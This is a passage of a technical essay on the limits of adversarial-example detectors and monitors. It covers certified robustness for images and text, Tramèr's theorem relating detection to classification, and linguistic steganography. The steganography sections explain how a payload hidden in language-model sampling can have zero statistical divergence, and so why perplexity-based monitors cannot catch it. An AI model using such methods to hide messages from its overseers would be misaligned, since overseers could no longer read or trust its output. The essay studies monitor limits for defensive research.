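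There is strong evidence that the second error is large. When they used real noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images, smoothing without noise training was correct and certified at a radius above zero for only 8.4% of the images. Their approximation gave 85.4%. The two figures should have been close if the approximation had matched the network's actual predictions under noise.

Some certificates use a Lipschitz constant K instead of sampling. A change of length s in the input alters the network's output by at most K × s. The linear digit classifier has K = 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so an image with a total of 1.96 has a radius of 1.96 / 2.8 = 0.7, as before. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit that is often far too loose to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the limit tight by using layers that preserve or shrink distances, so the product never exceeds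 1.

Their certificates need no noisy copies and avoid the 0.1% chance of error that Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical. But the method greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet, where their largest network, with two billion parameters, correctly classified 41% of unaltered images and certified 22% of images at a radius of 1. They did much better on CIFAR-10 at small radii. With extra training images from a diffusion model, their best network correctly classified 93% of unaltered images and certified 82% of images at a radius of 0.14 and 56% at 0.42.

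### Limits on each pixel

Many of the attacks described earlier limited the change to each pixel value rather than the total length of the change. A Euclidean certificate also covers these attacks, but only when the limit per value is small. If an attacker changes each of an image's d values by ε, the change has length ε√d, so a certificate of radius R covers any change of up to R/√d per value.

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 0.021 in every value. For an ImageNet photograph, it covers only 0.003, which is less than one step on the 256-level scale. Covering the common budget of 0.031 on ImageNet would take a radius of 12. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can be at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be above 3, more than three times the range from black to white.

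A different kind of noise would not help much. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved this for a broad class of distributions in which the noise added to each value is independent. The largest per-pixel change that smoothing can certify still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is no better than with Gaussian noise.

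The limit on Euclidean radii, however, stays at roughly 5σ at any resolution when the noise is Gaussian. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the Euclidean radius that also contains the factor 1/√d, but multiplies it by the size of a ball that holds most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that size grows in proportion to √d, so the two cancel.

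Cohen and colleagues add that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of four by four pixels cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter, so an image with four times the resolution in each direction can tolerate four times the σ if its main shapes are enough to identify it. The per-pixel limit then need not shrink, because the proof that it declines assumes σ stays the same as the number of pixels grows.

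### Certificates for text

Certificates for text count edits, because words have no equivalent of pixel brightness to adjust. *CluCERT* (2025) counts the positions where two texts of equal length have different words, which covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions. *AdaptDel* (2025) covers all three by using edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also reviews certificates that cover only swaps between listed synonyms, and others that cover text added at the end of a prompt or inserted within it.

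Most of these methods replace Gaussian noise with random masking, deletion or substitution of words, and again take a vote. Deletion is useful against insertions because it often removes the inserted words. Suppose a monitor makes fragments of a text by deleting each word with probability 0.9, and labels 90% of the fragments "harmful". If someone inserts five words, a fragment loses all five with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and what is left has the same distribution as a fragment of the original. At least 0.59 × 0.9 = 53% of the fragments therefore still get the label. With a sixth inserted word, the guaranteed share falls to 48%, which is no longer a majority.

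The direction of the edit also matters. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that a defender who certifies the received text has to consider the reverse of the attack, so protection against insertions requires a certificate that covers deletions. Suppose 90% of the received text's fragments get one label, and the original is the same text without 15 of its words. A fragment loses all 15 with probability 0.9¹⁵ = 0.206, and the fragments that do are also fragments of the original. Even if all the other fragments (79.4% of the total) had the label, at least (0.900 − 0.794) / 0.206 = 51% of the fragments without those words would have it too. This is a majority, so the original gets the same label.

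The number of edits is a poor measure of what an evader gives up. A paraphrase can change nearly every word of a text and keep its whole meaning, so an evader who only needs to preserve the meaning can move outside any small radius and lose nothing. Conversely, adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while staying inside the radius, and a classifier with a certificate for one insertion has to give both versions the same label.

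## A theorem for checking detection claims

Few detectors come with a proof of robustness, so readers usually have to rely on the designers' own attack results. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a way to check such results without running an attack. It proves that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε can build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 at least as often, though the classifier may be too slow to use.

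Researchers have tested robust classifiers longer and more carefully than detectors, so a reader can check a detector's claimed accuracy against that of the best robust classifier at half the detector's budget. If the detector's claimed accuracy is much higher, its designers have either made an unrecognized breakthrough in robust classification or overestimated their detector.

Tramèr illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.016 per pixel. The second is that a classifier paired with a detector has 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Apart from computing time, the two claims are equivalent. Yet most researchers would doubt the first, because the best classifier of the time reached about 79% at a budget of 0.016, while the second sounds more modest because people tend to think detection is easier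 than classification.

### From a detector to a classifier

A detector here means a classifier that may also reject an input instead of labelling it. It fails on an image if it mislabels or rejects the unaltered image, or if some change within the budget makes it accept the image with a wrong label. The share of images on which it fails is its robust risk with detection:

R(ε) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

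Here f is the detector, x the original image, y its true label, ⊥ a rejection and d the distance. Several monitors used together count as one detector, so the theorem also covers them.

The new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches every input within ε/2 of the original for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If there is none, it guesses.

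To see why this works, take an image x on which the detector does not fail, and suppose an attacker changes it into x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is bound to find something, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may stop at some other accepted input x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from the original:

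d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector gives the right label to every input it accepts within ε of x, so the label of x′ is right too.

The linear digit classifier illustrates this. Suppose every natural 3 has a total of at least 1.96, every natural 7 has a total of at most −1.96, and a detector rejects everything in between. An attacker with a budget of 0.04 per pixel can move the total by 0.04 × 78.4 = 3.14, which is not enough to cross the gap of 3.92, so the detector withstands that budget. If an attacker with half the budget moves a 3 from 1.96 to 0.39, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches totals from −1.18 to 1.96, where the only accepted inputs have a total of 1.96, so it returns 3. Checking the sign would have given the same answer here, but the construction also works for networks without such a shortcut.

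Error-correcting codes involve the same halving. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. But choosing the nearest valid message corrects only one flip, since two flips can turn 000 into 110, which is closer to 111. In Tramèr's construction, natural images correspond to valid messages and the search corresponds to decoding.

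### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse also holds for the usual image distances. Given a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2, a designer can build a detector for changes of up to ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker gets an altered image past this detector with a wrong label, every input within ε/2 of that image must have the same wrong label. This includes the point halfway back to the original, which is within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier fails to withstand a change of ε/2 on this image.

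This detector rejects images close to a decision boundary, whereas Yu and colleagues' step test flagged images too far from one. It can be slow because it must search for a differently labelled input. A quicker version uses a certificate and rejects any image it cannot certify. Both versions also reject natural images near a boundary, so accuracy on unaltered images may drop to the original classifier's robust accuracy.

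Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, built a working defence from this idea. It rejects images near the boundary and adapts the classifier to each batch of incoming images before labelling them. They reported 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. A slow detector built from the 79% classifier above would in theory do better, so their figure is plausible. However, the theorem does not strictly cover a classifier that keeps learning from the images it receives.

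### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the test to fourteen detectors. Many of their designers had not reported robust accuracy with detection, but it can be estimated from three error rates. The detector fails on an image only if the classifier mislabels the natural image, the detector rejects it, or the detector misses an attack on it. The failure rate is therefore at most the sum of these three rates, provided the designers' attacks were as strong as possible.

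For example, Raghuram and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 detector for a classifier that mislabelled 5% of natural images. The detector missed at most 19% of attacks of length 4 and rejected at most 20% of natural images, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 100% − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%.

The table shows eight of the comparisons. Budgets are Euclidean lengths unless marked "per pixel".

| Detector's designers | Images | Claimed accuracy | Budget | Half the budget | Best classifier Tramèr found at half the budget |
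|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 2.9 | 1.45 | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1.7 | 0.85 | 66% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.078 per pixel | 0.039 per pixel | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 66% | 0.031 per pixel | 0.016 per pixel | 79% |
| Xu, Evans and Qi | ImageNet | 67% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 54% |
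| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 76% | 0.039 per pixel | 0.020 per pixel | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 7% | 0.102 per pixel | 0.051 per pixel | 5% |

Twelve of the fourteen detectors implied a classifier better than any Tramèr knew of, and none of the papers mentioned this. Tramèr compares this to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong: the method would also prove something much stronger that its authors never discuss. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks and assumed the results would hold for all others. Researchers later broke many of these detectors.

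Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, and for nine of the twelve detectors they exceeded it by at least 11 percentage points. For the other three the gap was between 2 and 7 points, which is much weaker evidence. One of those three is the detector by Yu and colleagues, which combines two tests that were supposed to exclude each other. Its claimed accuracy at this large budget was so low that the check gave almost no warning, yet the later attack brought accuracy below 1%. An unremarkable result on this check is therefore not evidence that a detector works.

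Another of the three is the MNIST detector in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). Attackers facing it would either be caught more than 80% of the time or have to make their changes more than 150% larger. This doesn't contradict the theorem's factor of two, because the increase is relative to the designers' own classifier, while the factor of two is relative to the best classifier anyone could build.

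The comparison also depends on finding the best classifier, and Tramèr's figures for large perturbation budgets were sometimes too low. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) had already certified 19% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2, where Tramèr gives 10%. Even so, the classifier implied by Raghuram and colleagues' detector would be 37 points above the best known one. Their claim about MNIST was stranger still, because it allowed changes of length 8.9. That is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the image with one of another digit.

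Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison, because their figures do not depend on how strong an attack was used to test them. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.016 for changes to each pixel, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% with a budget of 0.031. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. The match is close, but it involves only two pairs of numbers. The theorem is also less informative here, as Tramèr acknowledges, because unlimited computation would let a defender certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget.

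### Does it matter that the classifier is slow?

A detection claim could be true without yielding a practical classifier. On CIFAR-10, a search within 0.016 per pixel covers up to nine brightness levels for each of 3,072 colour values, or about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. A gradient search would be quicker but might miss the accepted images. The detector's designers could therefore accept the theorem and reply that nobody knows how accurate such slow classifiers can be.

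Tramèr answers that robustness seems to depend more on data than on computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but what the classifiers learn does not carry over to new images. Other researchers had proved that, for a simple artificial task, more robustness requires more training examples, however much computation is available. The classifier in the theorem uses no extra examples, and it uses its extra computation only after training. Tramèr concedes that this does not settle the question, and treats a detection claim that implies a breakthrough as doubtful rather than refuted.

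Later work on training shows that computation can partly substitute for data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their 74% classifier on 300 million images from generative models, which require computation rather than new photographs. But a formula they fitted to many training runs predicts that accuracy at 0.031 will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

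Computation after training can matter too, at least in theory. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which a defender who computes after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The result rests on cryptographic assumptions, and the task is artificial. Each valid answer must extend a long calculation that can't be sped up by running steps in parallel, and encryption hides how far the calculation has got.

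Image classification has no obvious counterpart to this. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation of image defences that use extra computation on each input. None of those tested did better than ordinary fixed defences. Tramèr's answer therefore still looks right for image detectors, though this is a judgement about current methods.

### Patches, text and activations

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr points out that adversarial patches lack one. A patch attack replaces one connected area of an image, and the patch's size is usually the number of pixels in that area. Suppose an attacker puts a 100-pixel patch in the top left corner, and the classifier's search then changes 100 pixels in the bottom right. No single 200-pixel patch could make both changes, so a detector that withstands any such patch may still mislabel the resulting image.

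The notation of Palumbo and colleagues suggests a way to make the proof work without a distance. They describe a budget as a set of permitted changes, and combine two sets by making a change from one and then a change from the other. The proof then works as long as the detector withstands one permitted change followed by the reversal of another. For example, a detector that withstands any two patches yields a classifier that withstands one.

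Edit distance on text obeys the triangle inequality, so a detector that withstands ten word edits yields a classifier that withstands five. This conversion fails if the detector withstands only insertions. After an evader inserts five words, the classifier has to search by deleting words, and it may delete five of the original words instead. The result differs from the original text by five insertions and five deletions, which the detector isn't guaranteed to handle correctly.

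A limit on edits does little against paraphrasing, so a designer might prefer to limit changes in meaning. But a yes-or-no judgement that two texts mean the same is not a distance, because small shifts in meaning can add up over a chain of paraphrases. The theorem also assumes that each input has one correct label. Gluch and colleagues found that a related proof of theirs fails when an input, such as a request for a summary, can have several valid answers.

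Activations are lists of numbers, so Euclidean distance works for them. The theorem holds even if the evader is limited to activations that real text can produce, because the original activations meet that condition and the search can find them. The converse may fail, because the point halfway between two such sets of activations may not be one that any text produces.

A more basic obstacle is that many claims about text and activation monitors are made without a budget ε for how much the evader may change an input. If the evader may write anything, there is no ε to halve. The theorem also adds nothing when a monitor only labels inputs harmful or harmless, because that monitor is already a classifier. It becomes useful when a second monitor can reject an input as suspicious without labelling it harmful or harmless.

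### The comparison in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the best results from RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, whose newest entries are from 2024.

| Images | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same classifier on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
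| CIFAR-10 | length 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.031 per pixel | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.016 per pixel | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four records belong to *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small deviations of a trained network's internal features from their average. *MeanSparse* also reports an adaptive attack on a small network. The attack lowered accuracy further than a standard one did, but most of the improvement seems to have survived. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, so the true figures for the large networks may be somewhat lower.

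The detector by Lee and colleagues implied a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 0.039 per pixel, where Tramèr's best figure was 59%. The current record is 75.3% at the smaller budget of 0.031. Robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so the detector still implies a classifier more robust than any on the leaderboard. The same is true of the detector by Yin and colleagues, which implied 90% at a length of 0.85, and the one by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which implied 76% on ImageNet at 0.020 per pixel.

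The leaderboard does not settle the claim by Miller and colleagues, because it has no entries near a length of 1.45, where their detector implied a robust accuracy of 75%. The smoothed classifiers of 2019 had a certified accuracy of 30% at a radius of 1.5, so the best classifier today may well beat the 30% that Tramèr used. Still, a rise from 30% to 75% would be far larger than the rise at 0.031 per pixel, where the record went from the 66.6% that Palumbo and colleagues cited in 2023 to 75.3%.

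The theorem no longer gives a reason to doubt the ImageNet results for Feature Squeezing, the detector by Xu, Evans and Qi. Those results implied a classifier with 67% robust accuracy at a length of 0.5, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% at that length in 2022. By the converse theorem, a detector that rejects every image their classifier cannot certify would have about 71% robust accuracy at a length of 1.0, slightly more than Xu, Evans and Qi's results suggested. A detector that good is therefore possible, but the attacks by He and colleagues on smaller images are still evidence against the one that Xu, Evans and Qi built.

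## Whether a hidden message must make text look stranger

Unlike an attacker who alters a photograph, someone who hides a message in text they produce themselves has no original to stay close to, so a monitor can only check whether the text looks ordinary. The message may not have to make the text look less ordinary, even though the text must carry it somehow. If it did have to, the sender would face a trade-off between passing on information and blending in.

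Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something innocent-looking so that observers don't notice there is a message. Encryption hides only what a message says. The hidden message is called the payload, a text that carries one is a stegotext, and an ordinary text is a covertext. In the standard illustration, two prisoners, who may have agreed on a secret key beforehand, plan an escape by letter. A warden, who is the monitor, reads every letter and will stop the exchange if one looks suspicious. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) traces this illustration to a 1984 paper by Simmons.

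### Perplexity and divergence

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a token had probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3. The average surprise over a text of T tokens is

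H(x) = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

and the perplexity is 2 to the power of H(x). Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have an average surprise of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions instead of scoring one text. If P gives the probabilities of ordinary texts and Q those of stegotexts, the divergence is

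D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) lists both measures among the established ways to look for hidden messages in language model output.

Suppose a model is completing sentences about what people drank, and only four words are possible. A careless sender gives each word a two-bit code and writes the word whose code matches the next two bits of the hidden message. If the message bits are random, each word appears a quarter of the time.

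| Word | Ordinary probability | Careless sender | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit |
| coffee | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| water | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3 bits |
| juice | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3 bits |

Ordinary text averages 1.75 bits of surprise per word, a perplexity of 3.4. The careless sender's text averages 2.25 bits, a perplexity of 4.8. The divergence between the two is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 − ⅛ × 1 − ⅛ × 1 = 0.25 bits per word.

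A monitor can exploit this by counting how often "water" and "juice" appear. They appear about 10 times in 40 ordinary sentences and about 20 times in 40 of the sender's. A monitor that flags any set of 40 sentences where they appear 15 or more times would flag about 5% of the ordinary sets and 96% of the sender's.

Perplexity can miss differences that divergence picks up. A sender might write "tea" and "coffee" as often as normal but always use "water" where ordinary text would have used "juice". "Water" and "juice" are equally surprising, so the perplexity stays at 3.4. But "juice" never appears, and the chance of that in 50 ordinary sentences is about one in 800. Normal perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a text carries no payload.

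### Cachin's criterion

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the monitor's job as a hypothesis test of whether a text is innocent or carries a payload. He measured a scheme's security by the divergence between the distributions of innocent and payload-carrying texts, and called a scheme perfectly secure if that divergence is zero.

Any monitor that looks only at the text amounts to a list of texts that it flags. If stegotexts and ordinary texts have the same distribution, both are equally likely to be on the list, so a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate will catch exactly 5% of the stegotexts, no better than flagging texts at random. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2007) states that no statistical test can then reliably detect the message. This covers monitors that nobody has invented yet, much as a certificate for an image classifier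 covers every attack within its radius, except that here the guarantee protects the evader.

A small divergence still limits the monitor. The gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate can be at most √(0.35 × D), where D is the total divergence in bits over everything the monitor sees. For one word from the careless sender, the limit is 29 percentage points, and the best possible test achieves 25. Divergence adds up over a text and over many texts, so a monitor may detect a scheme over a thousand messages even if the scheme is safe for one. If the divergence is exactly zero, it stays zero however many messages the sender writes.

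### A claim that payloads always add complexity

If zero divergence is achievable, hiding a message need not make text look stranger. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, Shportko (2026) acknowledges that perfectly secure schemes exist for some kinds of source, but argues that a payload must leave another kind of trace. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

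Let M₁ be a covertext, P a payload, and M₂ a stegotext with the same meaning as M₁. Shportko's theorem is

K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length of the two texts. The last term grows so slowly that a long payload would outweigh it. The theorem would mean that hiding a 1,000-bit random message in a text adds nearly 1,000 bits to the text's complexity, however cleverly the sender spreads them out. Shportko calls this a "no free lunch" principle. It is a conservation argument, since it implies that the information can move around within the text but can't disappear from it.

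The proof relies on two definitions. Two texts have the same meaning if there is some description S from which a program can reconstruct either text with only a constant amount of extra information, meaning an amount that stays below a fixed limit however long the texts are. And an embedding is lossless if a fixed program can extract P from M₂. The proof then goes as follows, with K(x | y) standing for the complexity of x to someone who already has y:

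1. The extraction program gets P from M₂. The proof also gets S from M₂, and M₁ from S. So M₂ contains everything in the pair (M₁, P).
2. The embedding program gets M₂ from M₁ and P, so the pair also contains everything in M₂.
3. M₂ and the pair therefore have the same complexity, apart from a term of order log n.
4. The complexity of the pair is K(M₁) + K(P | M₁), again apart from a term of order log n.
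5. The sender chose the payload independently of the covertext and its meaning, so K(P | M₁) is at least K(P) minus a constant. Substituting this into the previous step gives the theorem.

### Where the proof fails

The definitions contradict step 5. According to the first definition, anyone who has S can reconstruct M₂ with a constant amount of extra information. The extraction program then gets P from M₂. So anyone who has S can also reconstruct P with a constant amount of extra information:

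K(P | S) = O(1)

But step 5 assumes that P is independent of S, which means that having S makes P at most slightly easier to describe:

K(P | S) ≥ K(P) − O(1)

Both assumptions can hold only if K(P) is below some constant. For a random payload of 1,000 bits, the definitions might imply that someone who knows the meaning needs 50 more bits to write out the payload, while independence implies that they need nearly all 1,000. Shportko concludes that complexity must rise only for payloads much more complex than log n, and for long texts no payload that satisfies both assumptions is that complex.

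The underlying mistake is to overlook that the same meaning can be worded in different ways. "We meet at noon" and "The meeting is at noon" mean the same thing, so a sender can hide one bit by choosing between them. Someone who knows only the meaning needs that extra bit to reproduce the sentence. A text with 100 such choices can hide 100 bits, and reproducing it takes 100 extra bits. The hidden message is in the choices that the meaning leaves open, but the definition allows only a fixed number of them.

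Step 1 also relies on an invalid inference, that S can be recovered from M₂ because M₂ can be recovered from S. A newspaper contains its headlines, but nobody can reconstruct it from one of them. The theorem is in fact false as stated. Suppose the "embedding" discards the covertext M₁ and sends the payload P unchanged, so that M₂ = P, and let S be the covertext followed by the payload. A short program can get either M₁ or M₂ from S, so the two count as having the same meaning, and extracting the payload from M₂ is trivial. The theorem would then require K(P) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n), which fails for any covertext of substantial complexity.

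Requiring that S be recoverable from each text would rule out this example but would not rescue the theorem. The covertext, the stegotext and S would then all contain the same information, and P could be recovered from the innocent covertext alone.

The theorem also fails when the wording can vary freely. Suppose a text's meaning takes 500 bits to describe and its wording involves 100 free choices between two equally natural options. An ordinary writer who makes these choices at random produces a text with a complexity of about 600 bits, and so does a sender who makes them according to a random 100-bit payload. The theorem gives 700 bits for the sender's text because it adds the payload to the random choices that the payload replaced. The theorem would be about right only if the ordinary writer's wording were completely predictable.

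One part of the proof still holds. A fixed program extracts the payload P from the stegotext M₂, so M₂ must be at least about as complex as P, or K(M₂) ≥ K(P) − O(1). This limits how large a payload can be, but not how well the sender can hide it.

### From complexity to perplexity

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Shportko proposes perplexity as a practical substitute. This is partly reasonable, because a good language model can compress text, and the compressed length puts an upper limit on the text's complexity. But Shportko assumes something much stronger, that a model's average surprisal is within some small error ε of the true complexity per token for every text.

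Shportko's experiment hides three bits in each sentence, or 0.15 bits per token in a 20-token sentence. The error in comparing two texts can be as large as 2ε, so the signal stands out reliably only if ε is below 0.075. Shportko concedes that this is the argument's strongest assumption and that a rigorous link between the detection score and complexity remains an open problem.

### The colour experiment

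Shportko tested the prediction on 300 texts of one to six sentences, taken from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. A language model rewrote each sentence to evoke one of eight colours without naming it, so each sentence carried three bits. To evoke red, for example, it changed "after months of effort" to "after months of bloodshed and effort". A second model identified the right colour 95.7% of the time.

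Each text then received a Binoculars score, which divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by a similar quantity computed from two related models. Its designers meant it for detecting AI-written text. Shportko compared the scores of the stegotexts with those of paraphrased versions:

| Texts | Mean score | Standard deviation | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With payload | 1.649 | 1.230 | 14.649 |
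| Paraphrased | 1.338 | 0.728 | 5.595 |

A paired t-test gave t = 5.11, which chance alone would produce less than once in a million experiments. But t grows with the number of pairs, so it is a poor measure of effect size. Dividing t by the square root of the number of pairs, 300, shows that the average difference was only about 0.3 standard deviations of the paired differences. The stegotext had the higher score in 63.3% of pairs. A monitor that had both versions and picked the higher-scoring one as the stegotext would therefore be wrong more than a third of the time, and a real monitor usually has only one version.

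The comparison also does not isolate the payload's effect. The prediction concerns stegotexts and their original covertexts, but Shportko does not report scores for the originals. Paraphrasing by a language model might lower the score of any text, with or without a payload, because it tends to smooth out unusual phrasing. Paraphrasing the original sentences as well would have tested this. The paraphrases also still carried some of the payload, since the second model identified the colour 54.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing.

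Every sentence carried the same three bits, so the experiment couldn't test the theorem's prediction that larger payloads raise the score more. The results do suggest that putting bloodshed into a sentence about a project makes the sentence more surprising. Shportko also cites an earlier test of acrostics, which spell out a message with initial letters, that found a far larger effect of 2.23 standard deviations. Both results concern particular encodings, so they are weak evidence about payloads in general.

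### Payload bits in place of random ones

A language model only supplies probabilities. A separate program picks each token at random according to them, which is why the same prompt can produce different replies. Suppose this program picks the drink in the earlier example by tossing a coin. Heads on the first toss means "tea", and tails then heads means "coffee". If both tosses are tails, a third decides between "water" and "juice". The words then come up with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which match the model's.

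A sender can replace the coin tosses with the bits of an encrypted payload, which look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Each word comes up as often as before, so the divergence is zero and the average perplexity is still 3.4. A receiver with the same model and prompt can recover the bits from the words and decrypt them. Each word carries an average of 1.75 bits, exactly the amount of randomness that ordinary sampling would have used. The careless sender, who was easy to catch, hid only slightly more, at 2 bits per word.

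*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives the general result that an encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the payload and the text, which links the two without changing the distribution of either. Earlier, *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) built perfectly secure schemes for simple statistical sources, with payloads that approached the limit set by the source's randomness.

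A defender of the complexity theorem could object that computers rarely use true randomness. They usually stretch a short random seed into a long list of numbers that only look random. An ordinary text made this way has low complexity, because a short program containing the model, the prompt and the seed could reproduce it. Hiding a long, truly random payload would therefore raise the text's complexity, perhaps enormously. But the ordinary text and the stegotext have similar perplexities, so perplexity does not reveal the difference. Detecting it would require distinguishing the generator's output from true randomness, which no efficient test can do if the generator is secure.

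### A range-coding scheme

Real probabilities are seldom exact powers of one half, and much of the research has tried to handle this without distorting the distribution. According to Yan and colleagues' survey, four recent schemes leave the distribution unchanged at every step. One is SparSamp, by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025). *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) presents another, which adapts a classic data compression method and mixes in fresh shared random numbers for each token. Yan and Murawaki prove that every token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it.

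They tested the scheme with random 128-bit payloads and three older open models, using 1,000 texts for each model and method. The table gives the median perplexities.

| Method | GPT-2 | OPT-1.3b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, no payload | 81.1 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| SparSamp | 83.6 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Range coding | 82.8 | 72.7 | 75.2 |

The stegotexts had slightly higher perplexity than ordinary text in some cases and slightly lower in others. With Llama-2-7b, range coding hid about 3.6 bits per token, more than the colour scheme hid in a whole sentence. At those rates, a 128-bit message takes about 36 tokens with range coding and 43 sentences with the colour scheme. If hiding a message always raised perplexity, the increase should have been clearer with range coding, because it hides far more bits in the same amount of text.

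Yan and Murawaki also trained three neural networks to tell the stegotexts from ordinary output. The networks' accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Three people judged a mixture of both kinds and were right 46.6% to 50.6% of the time. These failures alone would be weak evidence, for the same reason that failed attacks on a classifier are, but they matter here because they agree with a proof that covers all tests on the choice of tokens.

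Some earlier schemes come close to zero divergence without reaching it. ADG had an average divergence of 0.00016 bits per token with GPT-2. A 128-bit payload takes about 27 tokens, so the total divergence is around 0.004 bits. At that level, no monitor could beat guessing by more than about 4 percentage points on a single text. Over 100 texts, the limit rises to about 38 points. Another scheme, Meteor, had a divergence of 0.042 bits per token, which puts the limit at about 67 points for a single text. Actual monitors may do much worse than these limits.

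### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers which tokens appear but not where the text ends. In Yan and Murawaki's scheme, the text ends when the payload is complete, which may be in the middle of a sentence. They argue informally that this reveals nothing useful. Their detectors could not have used differences in length, because each stegotext was paired with an ordinary text of the same length. Yan and colleagues list abrupt endings among the field's open problems. This looks like a weakness of the scheme rather than the principle, since a text need not end where its payload does.

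Software can also fail to implement the mathematics exactly. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cao, Wang and Hu on detecting the traces that finite-precision arithmetic leaves in supposedly provably secure schemes. For example, rounding might reduce the probability of some very rare words to zero. A monitor that finds such traces has detected a flaw in the implementation, and more precise arithmetic should make the traces harder to find.

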